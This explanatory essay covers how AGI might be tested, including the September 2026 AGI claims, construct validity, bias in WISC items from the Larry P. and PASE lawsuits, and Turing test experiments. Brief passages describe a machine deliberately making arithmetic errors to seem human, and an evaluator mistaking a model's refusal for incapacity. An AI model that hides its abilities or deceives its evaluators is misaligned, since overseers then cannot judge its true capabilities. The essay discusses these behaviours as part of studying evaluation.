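# Testing for Artificial General Intelligence: Telling Capability Apart from Agreement with a Group's Values

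## General intelligence, capability and value conformity

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does only one. Researchers have proposed tests for it since 1950, when Alan Turing described the imitation game, in which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. No test is generally accepted, partly because people define intelligence in dozens of ways. A less discussed reason is that many questions put to AI systems have an answer that some group approves of, such as a government, company, party or profession, and a system can score points by giving that answer. The score then reflects both how well the system reasons and how closely it agrees with the group's ideology, used here as a neutral term for any group's outlook.

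### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer software on its own. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he was less specific about the timing, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI, as Business Standard noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

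Jensen Huang hedged less, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He runs Nvidia, which makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. In the full post, which Fox Business printed in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he gives the number of chips, congratulates OpenAI and promises 400,000 more, but he does not define AGI.

The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, replied four days later. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man had defined AGI, specified a test or said how much evidence would be enough, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It found evidence on several of the proposed dimensions and no direct evaluation on others. It also warned against crediting one system with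 another's work. OpenAI had just disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but a stronger internal model had produced it and Astra had only formalised and verified it.

The Society may have been a little hard on Brockman. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was relying on OpenAI's own formula for AGI, which is systems that are generally smarter than humans. But Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the formula means, what the system must be smarter at, and with what tools and memory. Until someone answers those questions, testers have nothing to measure.

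Huang's case is odder because he has used definitions before. He and Nvidia once defined AGI as top-tier scores on professional and standardised exams. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. Fortune (2026) explained that Fridman had offered him a very unusual test, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang has now claimed at least twice that AGI has arrived, and the September post does not specify which measure he was using.

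### What people mean by AGI

Definitions of AGI differ on how broad and how advanced a system's abilities must be, and on whether it must be able to learn new tasks. Peter Voss, one of the researchers who first used the term, recalls an early definition that covered all three, describing a system that could learn to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's charter leaves out learning and adds an economic criterion, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Johnson objects that this wording contains a value judgement, since wages, laws and institutions determine which work counts as valuable. Values can therefore enter through the definition, before anyone writes a test.

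The breadth of a system's abilities is easy to confuse with their level. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), separates the two by comparing a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Similarly, an office temp who does payroll on Monday, rebooks a cancelled conference on Tuesday, and has learned a filing system without explanation by Friday shows generality, even if others in the office are better at each task.

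Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using five families of definition and one sceptical position. The claim was supported only under the definitions based on task performance. It was not supported under those based on levels of capability, the psychology of human abilities, or efficiency in learning new skills. The economic definitions gave no result because there was too little data on whether AI was replacing workers, and the sceptical position did not allow a yes-or-no answer. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement.

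Commentary on newer models shows the same pattern of defining AGI before judging whether a model has reached it. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defined AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, then judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. The consultancy Forrester applied its own definition to Astra and gave its verdict in the title *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Readers can disagree with either verdict, but they know which definition it is based on.

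### Capability, propensity and value conformity

*Capability* is what a system can do when given a task. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats a model as having a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried, barring bad luck in the circumstances. A woman who can swim still has that capability while she sits in a meeting, though nobody there can see it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) therefore distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it and is all that testers observe.

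*Propensity* is what a system tends to do, say or favour when it could respond in several ways. A driver who keeps to the limit on an empty road, in a car that can reach 200 kilometres an hour, has the capability to speed but little propensity to do so. Safety researchers worry about a similar case, in which a model may be able to explain how to make a biological weapon but decline to do so.

Propensities also affect scores on tasks that look like plain tests of skill. The usual statistical model of a test assumes that more ability always means a better chance of success, but that assumption fails for a trait like caution, where too much does as much harm as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore gives each question a lower bound b_l and an upper bound b_u on the trait, and a system is likely to succeed when its own level, θ, falls between them. Moderate risk aversion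 might help a system answer a question about investing a pension, for instance, while too little or too much would hurt. The researchers built benchmarks for four traits, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in their performance on the tasks. A difference between two scores is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of a difference in ability.

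*Value conformity* is the degree to which a model's answers match the values or ideology of a particular group. A job applicant shows it when every interview answer echoes the company's published principles. It is always measured relative to a group, so the same applicant might score near zero at a firm with different principles.

*Steering* means shaping the views a model expresses, by any of several technical methods. A shop manager does something similar by giving staff a script for customers who ask about a recalled kettle. The script changes what the staff say without changing what they know about the kettle.

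OpenAI's launch of Astra shows how easily claims about these properties can be combined. TechSpot reported that the company introduced the model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned", a phrase that joins a claim about capability (intelligence) to one about propensity (alignment). OpenAI described alignment fairly modestly, as things like understanding what users intend and respecting the limits of a task, but the word can cover much more. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes alignment with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests from alignment with values. Anyone who uses the word in that last sense has to specify whose values they mean.

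### How developers train and steer a language model

Developers build a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of text, and its internal numbers are adjusted so that it predicts the next word better. It has to learn a good deal about chemistry to predict the text of chemistry textbooks well, and about political parties to predict their manifestos. At this stage it can continue a text in the voice of a liberal or a Leninist. The developer then narrows the model's range of responses with further training. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate sample answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the developer rewards the model for producing the preferred kind. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Whoever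 deploys the model can add standing instructions that it receives before each conversation, and researchers can alter its internal activity while it runs. All of these methods can instil political positions, such as a view on land reform, as well as useful habits, such as answering the question that the user asked.

A model's values may not sit in a separate layer, where a developer could swap one ideology for another without changing the rest of the model. Gabriel doubts a closely related idea, which he calls the "simple thesis", that developers can solve the technical problem of alignment and then load whatever values they like. He doubts it because the methods engineers use to build a system may influence which values they can put into it. Researchers would need experiments to measure how much steering disturbs a model's abilities.

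A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Sums are scored against an answer key, while essays may be scored by a human or another language model. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The answer key for those problems does not depend on anyone's politics, but in other subjects it might.

### Knowing a doctrine and affirming it

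For a test of capability, knowing a doctrine means being able to state it, apply it to new cases and work out what follows from it. Affirming it means putting it forward as true. People often do one without the other. A historian can explain the divine right of kings without believing in it, and a child can recite the catechism with conviction without knowing what "consubstantial" means. A theologian may both understand and believe the catechism. The child and the theologian can give identical written answers until someone asks a question that isn't in the catechism.

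The same problem is more acute with language models because their training data includes both the group's doctrine and commentary on it. A transcript full of approved answers may not show whether the model understands the doctrine and agrees with it, affirms it without understanding it, or understands it and says what its training rewarded.

An examiner who confuses a model's capability with its agreement with a group's values can make two errors. The examiner may credit the model with reasoning it has not shown because it fluently expresses the approved opinions. The examiner may also mark the model as unable to answer when it rejects the approved answer or declines to give one.

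A hypothetical example shows how the errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 70 on fact and logic and 30 whose marked answer is right only if one accepts a certain group's values. Model A, whose answers tend to reflect those values, gets 60 of the 70 and 27 of the 30, for a total of 87. Model B, whose answers often conflict with them, gets 66 of the 70 and 9 of the 30, for a total of 75. B did better on the questions that don't depend on the group's values, but anyone who sees only the totals would choose A.

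Suppose a political party has tuned a model on its economic programme. The model fluently explains that if the tariff on imported steel is abolished, manufacturers will spend the savings on new staff, whose payroll taxes will pay for technical colleges. Then someone asks what would happen if manufacturers kept the savings as profit. The correct answer is that steel would still be cheaper, but the colleges would lose their funding because there would be no new payroll taxes. The model cannot give this answer and says instead that manufacturers will hire. An examiner who only marked the model's answers against the manifesto would have missed this failure and recorded an excellent result.

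A model that fails to reason from a changed premise may be unable to trace the consequences. Or its training may have taught it never to suppose the original premise false, even for the sake of argument, though it could easily solve the same puzzle about another country's fish tariff. An examiner who concludes from one such reply that the model "cannot reason about economics" may be mistaking trained unwillingness for inability while trying to avoid mistaking agreement for ability.

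### Why the errors matter

A health ministry that wants a model to draft advice for patients will probably test the candidate models on its own guidelines. It may have good reason to want a model that follows them. But if it treats agreement with the guidelines as medical competence, it can end up choosing a model that does well only on cases the guidelines cover, and marking down one that pointed out an obsolete dosage. The ministry would do better to test and weigh conformity separately from competence.

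In regulation, mistaking refusal for incapacity is the more dangerous error. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The drafters of the safety chapter in the accompanying Code of Practice explained on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the core of this category is risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a model politely refuses to plan an attack on a power grid and an evaluator takes the refusal for ignorance, the model looks safer than it is, because anyone who gets around the refusal can still use the ability. The Code distinguishes capabilities from propensities, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must examine both. The law firm BCLP lists examples from the appendix, which classes offensive cyber skill as a capability and lawlessness and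 discriminatory bias as propensities. Evaluators still have to work out whether a given answer reveals a capability or a propensity.

Public claims about AGI affect payments and investment, so the people who make them have a reason to prefer a test that is easy to pass. Until April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, The Next Web reported in its coverage of Huang's post. These incentives don't make the claims false. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI also determines when anyone can announce its arrival, and with that, valuations, the timing of regulation and states' decisions to build or buy. A government could similarly declare its national model the most intelligent in the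 world based on an exam that its own officials wrote.

The field has not generally accepted the September announcements either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thinks it is close or "sort of" here. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI has yet to arrive, though in November he raised his estimate of the chance of it arriving by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

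## What makes a test of intelligence valid

Nobody can observe intelligence directly in a person or a machine, so nobody can check an intelligence test the way a carpenter checks a tape measure against a steel rule. Psychologists faced this problem decades before AI developers did, and their standards for judging a test apply to language models with few changes.

### Construct validity

Psychologists call a property they can't observe directly, such as anxiety, cheerfulness or general intelligence, a *construct*. Researchers suppose that people have each construct to some degree, and that this affects how they do on a test. *Construct validity* is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

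Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguish construct validation from easier kinds of validation, which rely on a standard that the people involved accept. An employer can compare scores on a block-stacking test with how well the applicants later do their jobs. A teacher can compare a multiple-choice spelling test with a dictation from the same week, or draw exam questions evenly from a syllabus. Construct validation is needed when no standard is fully adequate, as with AGI.

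"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of an imaginary "test X", whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.) Somebody might claim that test X measures proneness to anxiety, but it might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would sweat too. The researcher then finds that scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Scores on a test of ambition should also correlate with social class, career aims and values, but scores on test X hardly do, so the ambition theory looks wrong.

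The near-zero correlations matter as much as the strong ones. A developer who claims that a benchmark measures reasoning likewise has to show that scores don't just reflect agreement with whoever wrote the answers.

A test can also become better than the judgements that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first trusted it because its readings roughly matched what felt hot, but it proved more consistent than touch, and physicists eventually explained why it worked. People now trust a thermometer over their sense of touch. Similarly, psychologists first valued the Binet scale, an early intelligence test, because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, a psychologist would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement.

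A test of AGI could become more reliable than the intuitions behind it in the same way. But people came to trust the thermometer because of regularities that didn't depend on anyone's sense of touch, such as different samples of the same material melting at the same reading. A government exam has no such support if its results agree only with the officials' own ratings of the candidates.

The psychologist Samuel Messick widened the idea in a 1989 survey of validity. He argued that testers validate a particular interpretation and use of a score, so a French exam can be good evidence of someone's French but poor evidence of their intelligence. He also described two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct, as a driving test does if the candidate never has to park. Its scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which is called *construct-irrelevant variance*.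 This happens when wordy questions in a maths exam lose slow readers marks despite their ability in maths, or when an answer key rewards a political opinion.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this search for rival explanations into a procedure, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations. Suppose a team measures the reasoning skill of fifty language models and their agreement with a party's programme, each by multiple choice and by essay. The two reasoning scores should correlate strongly even though the formats differ, which is *convergent validity*. They should also correlate more strongly with each other than with either measure of agreement, which is *discriminant validity*. If the multiple-choice reasoning score correlates more strongly with the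 multiple-choice agreement score than with the essay reasoning score, the team has probably measured skill at multiple choice, or agreement with the party.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the procedure to 56 AI benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They ran 53 models, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since two benchmarks of different capabilities often correlated as strongly as two benchmarks of the same capability. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format correlated more strongly than benchmarks that shared a concept.

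The clearest failure was BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, so capability was affecting a score meant to measure values. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, so a company could easily mistake an improvement in reasoning for an improvement in fairness.

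The correlation between scores on different capability benchmarks may reflect a general ability that helps with every task, which is roughly what people who expect AGI hope to find. It could just as well reflect something irrelevant that the benchmarks share. If a ministry wrote exams in history, law and philosophy and marked all three against the same official handbook, models that followed the handbook would do well on all three, and the exams would show excellent convergent validity. Evaluators would need a separate measure of agreement with the handbook to detect the problem.

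### A simple model of a test score

A rough equation shows how agreement can distort a score:

score = a × capability + b × agreement with the answer key's values + error

Here *a* and *b* are weights that depend on how the testers built the test, and the error includes luck, such as a good guess. In a valid test of capability, *b* is near zero, so two equally capable models get about the same score whatever their opinions.

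The weights show why a ranking can reverse, as it did in the earlier 100-question example. This time 80 items are neutral and 20 are value-dependent, meaning that the answers marked correct assume a particular group's values.

| | Neutral items (80) | Value-dependent items (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 (75%) | 20 (100%) | 80 |
| Model B | 68 (85%) | 4 (20%) | 72 |

Model A again scores higher, by 8 points, even though it does worse on the neutral items. If capability is the share of neutral items a model gets right, and agreement is the share of value-dependent items it gets right, then their weights, *a* and *b*, are 80 and 20. Model B gains 8 points on A from its 0.10 lead in capability, but loses 16 from A's 0.80 lead in agreement.

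If both models kept the same percentages, A would overtake B once more than one item in nine depended on values, which is only 12 items in a test of 100. The harm a given *b* does therefore depends on how much the models' opinions differ. Among models with nearly identical opinions, 20 value-dependent items would barely affect the ranking.

Luck could plausibly explain B's lead on the neutral items. If each item counts as an independent trial, a gap of 10 percentage points on 80 items is only about 1.6 standard errors. At the same percentages, the testers would need about 126 neutral items for the gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

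Users of this test can at least see the problem, because they can score the two kinds of item separately. Now suppose that every item requires capability and agreement in equal measure, so that *a* and *b* are both 50. A model with capability of 0.9 and agreement of 0.5 scores 70, and so does a model with capability of 0.5 and agreement of 0.9. Adding a thousand more items of this kind would shrink the error, but nobody could tell the two models apart by their scores.

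To estimate *b*, testers need some items that don't depend on values, or an independent measure of how far each model agrees with the answer key. Another option is to use matched items, which keep the logic fixed and change only whose views the answer favours. Testers also need a sample of models in which capability and agreement don't always go together. If every capable model in the sample has had the same political training, no statistical method can separate the effect of capability from that of agreement.

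The equation is a simplification. A model usually needs some knowledge even to give the approved opinion, and it may lose marks by declining to answer.

### The question about a smaller child

A question whose scoring depended on values became famous in two American lawsuits over IQ tests. Examiners giving the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC) asked children what was "the thing to do" if a much smaller boy or girl started a fight with them. The revised edition's manual awarded two points for answers such as walking away or finding out what was the matter. Robert Williams, a psychologist who testified against the tests, objected that Black communities taught children to hit back when hit. Children who answered as they had been taught would therefore lose points.

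The first ruling was *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. California schools had placed Black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", largely because of their IQ scores. Judge Robert Peckham heard that Black six- and seven-year-olds missed the fight item more than twice as often as White children of the same age, and he attributed the difference to culture. David Wechsler, who had devised the test, had said that a child from Harlem who thought he should fight back ought to get credit, but the manual stayed the same. Peckham's main objection was that the publishers had developed the tests on White children, and that for Black children validity was "assumed, not established". He barred California schools from using standardised intelligence tests to place Black pupils in these classes without the court's approval.

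The test-makers and the officials who relied on their tests made a serious case that American schools and employers demand certain skills, and that the tests measured those skills and predicted which children would struggle to learn them. Lloyd Humphreys, a psychologist who testified for the state, said that schools exist to pass on society's culture to the young. On that view, a low score is useful to a school even if the questions favour one culture.

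Peckham replied that the tests predicted poorly, and worse for Black children. WISC scores correlated with school grades at 0.25 for White children and 0.14 for Black children in one study, and at 0.46 and 0.20 in another. Professor Thorndike, another defence witness, thought that the tests predicted later achievement almost as well for Black children. He attributed the difference partly to the narrower spread of their scores, which tends to lower a correlation.

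On Messick's view, the answer depends on how the score is interpreted. Agreement with the school's rules about fighting may well belong in a WISC score that is used to forecast how a child will do at school, but it is construct-irrelevant if the score is meant to measure mental ability. The defence is much stronger if the score is a forecast, yet the label on the classroom door implied that it measured mental ability.

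A year later, in *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon* (1980), Judge John Grady of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois reached the opposite verdict. Black children made up 62% of pupils in Chicago's public schools and 82% of those in the equivalent special classes. Grady found the experts on both sides unconvincing, so he went through the tests himself, question by question. He found "strong reason to believe" that the fight item was racially biased, and listed seven more Wechsler items and one from the Stanford-Binet test that he thought schools should not use. One of these questions was why it is better to give money to a charity than to a street beggar. The manual gave no points for answering that the beggar might keep the money himself, though Williams observed that one would want the beggar to keep it.

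Grady still ruled for the school board. He reasoned that nine doubtful items among hundreds would hardly change a child's score, and a psychologist and several other people considered further evidence before the school moved a child. In terms of the equation, he found that *b* was above zero but judged it too small to matter for this use.

The two rulings have never been fully reconciled. An appeals court upheld part of Peckham's decision and reversed part of it. His ban remains in place, according to a memo from California's education department, *Special Education Assessment of African American Students* (Calomese, 2022), although the type of class it concerned no longer exists.

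### Differential item functioning

The Chicago case also raised the question of what evidence would show that an item is biased. Grady relied on a study in which Black children failed the fight item about twice as often as White children. The school board cited another, in which the item was about as hard, relative to the rest of the test, for Black children as for White. Both findings could be true. A group with a lower average on the whole test will fail most of its items more often, including the arithmetic, so failure rates alone can't pick out the biased ones. (Both sides in Chicago agreed that the lower average reflected no innate difference. They disagreed about whether poverty or the tests had caused it.)

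A better comparison holds ability constant. An item shows *differential item functioning* when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right:

P(correct | ability θ, group 1) ≠ P(correct | ability θ, group 2)

Koh, Abbatiello and McLaughlin (1984), in *Cultural Bias in WISC Subtest Items*, came close to this comparison with seven of the items that Grady had suspected. They examined the test records of 360 Chicago children, half Black and half White, with average IQs of 75.5 and 74.6. None of the seven items showed a significant difference between the two groups. On the fight item, for example, 73% of the Black children and 71% of the White children passed. Two of the three researchers worked for the school board that had won the case. Every child had an IQ between 55 and 85, so the result may not hold for children outside that range.

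Among the wrong answers, 34 White children and 28 Black children said they would fight back, or something similar, and eight White children and three Black children thought the beggar should keep the money. Williams may have been right that these items penalised certain values but wrong about which children held them. A child of either race who believed in hitting back still lost the points. Koh and colleagues cite an earlier complaint by Mercer and Brown that this part of the WISC required children to agree with "Anglo" values as well as know them. Comparing the children by race can't settle that complaint, because testing it requires grouping them by what they believe. Testers who compare American models with Chinese ones could make the same mistake by grouping models by country instead of by values.

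Matching has another weakness, because Koh and colleagues selected children by IQs that came from the same test. If a bias ran through the whole test, it would lower the IQs of the children it affected, and children with equal scores would not have equal ability. Grady thought such a bias far-fetched. The average Black score was lower on every item, and he doubted that the test-makers could have accidentally biased all 328 items of the revised WISC. But the items shared authors, a language and a style of examination, so a single cause could affect them all. Still, a moral disagreement seems unlikely to stop a child from finding the way out of a maze.

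Testers of language models can avoid this circularity by comparing models that do equally well on neutral items, such as arithmetic and logic. If those models' marks on a question about land reform depend on whether they agree with the view of landlords in the answer key, the testers should suspect that the question measures agreement rather than ability.

### Criteria for tests of machine intelligence

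A test that works for people may fail for machines. Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that a computer, unlike a person, could do well on IQ puzzles just by running a collection of programs written for those puzzles. They surveyed the tests proposed for machines and rated them on twelve criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Valid | The test captures intelligence itself and not a related quantity |
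| Informative | The result is a number or a set of numbers |
| Wide range | The test covers everything from low intelligence to superintelligence |
| General | It can apply to anything from a fly to a learning program |
| Dynamic | It takes direct account of learning and adaptation over time |
| Unbiased | It favours no culture or species |
| Fundamental | It doesn't need revision whenever technology changes |
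| Formal | It has a precise definition, ideally a mathematical one |
| Objective | It doesn't rely on opinions, such as those of human judges |
| Fully defined | Its authors have left no part unspecified |
| Universal | It doesn't treat human beings as the model of intelligence |
| Practical | Testers can run it quickly and automatically |

They also noted whether each proposal was really a test, a definition or something in between.

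No proposal is likely to satisfy all twelve criteria, because some of them conflict. In Legg and Hutter's own proposal, universal intelligence, being *general* conflicts with being *practical*. It combines a system's performance across every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. It could in principle rank anything that can act and receive rewards, but nobody can calculate the result exactly, because the weights depend on a measure of complexity that no program can compute. The C-Test, a set of sequence puzzles by José Hernández-Orallo, uses a computable measure of complexity instead, and people have taken it. But it is less *dynamic*, since a system that only solves puzzles never has to deal with the consequences of its own actions.

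A test can also be objective but biased. Two examiners using the WISC manual would nearly always agree on how many points a child should get for walking away from a fight, so their own opinions hardly affect the score. But the score still depends on the opinion of the person who wrote the manual. An automatically marked benchmark can have the same flaw, which is easy to overlook because the marking is consistent.

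### A review of 445 AI benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, examined how far AI researchers follow such standards. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out papers that didn't fit, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, they recorded the benchmark's purpose, tasks and scoring method, and what its authors claimed.

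Most of the papers, 78.2%, defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions were common in alignment benchmarks, which often concerned ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, a first step towards showing convergent validity. Only 16.0% compared models using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, which readers need to judge whether a lead like Model B's was more than luck.

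Scoring methods can also reward value conformity. Exact matching, used in 81.3% of the benchmarks, gives credit only for answers identical to the one in the key. This works for arithmetic, but on a disputed question, a model that argues well for a different answer gets no credit.

These figures measure how often papers follow good practice, not whether their benchmarks are valid. A paper counted towards the 53.4% if its authors made a case for their benchmark, even a weak one. When two of the experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

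Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, of which the most relevant is to measure the intended ability and nothing else. They found that 21.1% of the benchmarks demanded answers in a particular format, such as a structured data file, so a model could reason correctly and still lose the mark over a missing bracket. They advise testing such side skills separately and letting the model try again. For GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, they suggest that models submit an expression and leave the arithmetic to a computer. Differences in values are harder to deal with in this way, because a model that disagrees with the answer key will probably lose the same mark on every attempt.

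## Tests based on human likeness, human abilities and human work

A test of general intelligence needs something to compare a machine with, and people are the obvious choice because hardly anyone disputes that they are generally intelligent. Researchers have tested whether machines can talk like people, show the mental abilities that psychologists measure, and do the jobs people do. In each case, somebody has to decide what counts as a good result, and a group's values can affect the score through that decision.

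### Turing's imitation game

Turing adapted his test from a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them written questions and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

In the version of the Turing test that became standard, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the person. After a few minutes the interrogator decides which one is, and the machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance. In 1950 Turing made the more modest prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

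Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that people could settle by experiment. The interrogator can ask about anything, so a machine that has memorised good answers on one topic will do badly when the subject changes. This freedom is still the test's main advantage over a benchmark with a fixed list of questions, which developers can prepare for.

But the test has always measured human likeness as well as ability, so a machine can lose by displaying an ability that people lack. In one of Turing's imagined exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is too low by 100. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would give it away.

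### The experiment in which judges chose the machine

Language models can now pass the standard version of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators used two side-by-side chat windows for up to five minutes, then chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

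The machine witnesses were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. ELIZA served as a check, since interrogators who couldn't recognize it as a machine would probably be guessing. Every language model received a basic prompt saying that it was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 also received *persona* instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives each system's win rate, which is how often interrogators picked it as the human over the real person.

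| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the people it was competing against. Those games lasted only five minutes, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

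The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. The instructions changed the model's propensities but not its capabilities, such as its knowledge of chemistry or its skill at logic. A reader who saw only the two figures might think they came from models of different generations.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine the Turing test result. Every AI system needs some instructions, and a language model with none would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being one. They are right that the result shows an ability to imitate people. They also acknowledge that the models had trouble working out for themselves what would seem human, since they needed to be told how to behave even when they knew they were in a Turing test. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone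 had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old too.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the most reliable reasons for choosing a witness as the human was that the witness didn't know something any AI should know. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be a modern AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to match their idea of an AI. This explains how a machine could seem more human than real people.

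Another team argued in 2025 that the studies reporting a pass had not followed Turing's instructions faithfully, and proposed a stricter protocol. The protocol restored the three-player game, removed the time limit, and added a round in which a man imitates a woman, as in the parlour game. The extra round provides a benchmark by showing how often interrogators go wrong when the impostor is human. When the team tested GPT-4-Turbo this way, all but one of the participants identified the machine.

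The two results are compatible. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and Jones and Bergen note that interrogators in earlier three-party tests caught older language models more than 90% of the time. Their 15-minute games make it less likely that time pressure explains the newer models' success, although interrogators given a whole afternoon might still do better. The man-imitates-woman round is still worth keeping, because without it testers can't tell how much of a machine's success comes from interrogators being easy to fool.

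### What judges expect of people like themselves

If the test measures how well a player matches the interrogator's expectations, it matters where those expectations came from. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that the test captures what a population expects normal human behaviour to be, which can differ from how its members behave. The human witnesses increase this difference because they are trying to win, so they act as they think a person ought to act. The paper cites the philosopher Saul Traiger's warning that the test is unlikely to work if the players come from very different cultures.

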